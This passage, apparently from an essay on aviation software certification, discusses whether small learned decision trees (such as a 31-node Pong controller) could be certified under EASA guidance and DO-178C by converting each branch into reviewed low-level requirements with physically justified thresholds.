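But readability alone would not raise EASA's limit on assurance levels. A decision tree learned from data is still machine learning, so Issue 02's exclusion of levels A and B would apply to it as well as to a neural network.

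Very small models may be able to avoid this problem. Engineers could examine every branch of the learned tree and write the ones they accept as low-level requirements, which a programmer would then implement as conventional code. The 31-node Pong controller, for example, has 16 leaves, so it would need about 16 requirements. DO-178C allows requirements that arise from design decisions and have no direct link to a higher-level requirement, provided that those responsible for the safety assessment review them. The finished code would trace to requirements, and structural coverage would again show which logic had been tested, because each test would follow only one path through the tree.

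The difficult part is justifying the thresholds. If the tree triggers braking for obstacles closer than 40 m, an engineer has to show from the physics why 40 m is right, or correct it. It is not enough that the number came from training. If the engineers can justify every branch, machine learning has merely helped them find a design they could in principle have written themselves.

It is not yet clear where regulators would set the boundary. EASA says its guidance is not aimed at rule-based algorithms it has already certified, but leaves the exact boundary for each technique to later issues of the guidance. An authority might reasonably ask whether the engineers had examined the rules or only copied them from the tree. The method also cannot be used for the networks that interpret camera images.
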